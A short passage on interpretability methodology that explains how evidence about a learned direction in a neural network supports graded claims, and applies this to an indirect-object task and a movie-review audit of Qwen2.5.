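All of these claims hold only for the kinds of input the researcher tested, which she should name. Even if the strongest claim is true, other directions may store the same variable. To say that the network uses only this direction, she would have to show that disabling it stops the behavior and that searches elsewhere find no others. This is difficult because backup components can keep the behavior going after she disables a direction that the network normally uses.

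In the Mary and John task, the direction in the layer 8 MLP supports only a weakened form of the first claim, because swapping it rarely changes the answer. The direction in the residual stream, which known heads write and read, comes close to supporting the strongest claim.

In the movie-review audit, the evidence for "cherished" in layer 10 supports the third claim but not the fourth. A researcher could say that Qwen2.5 uses this site slightly, but not that the learned direction carries the site's contribution.
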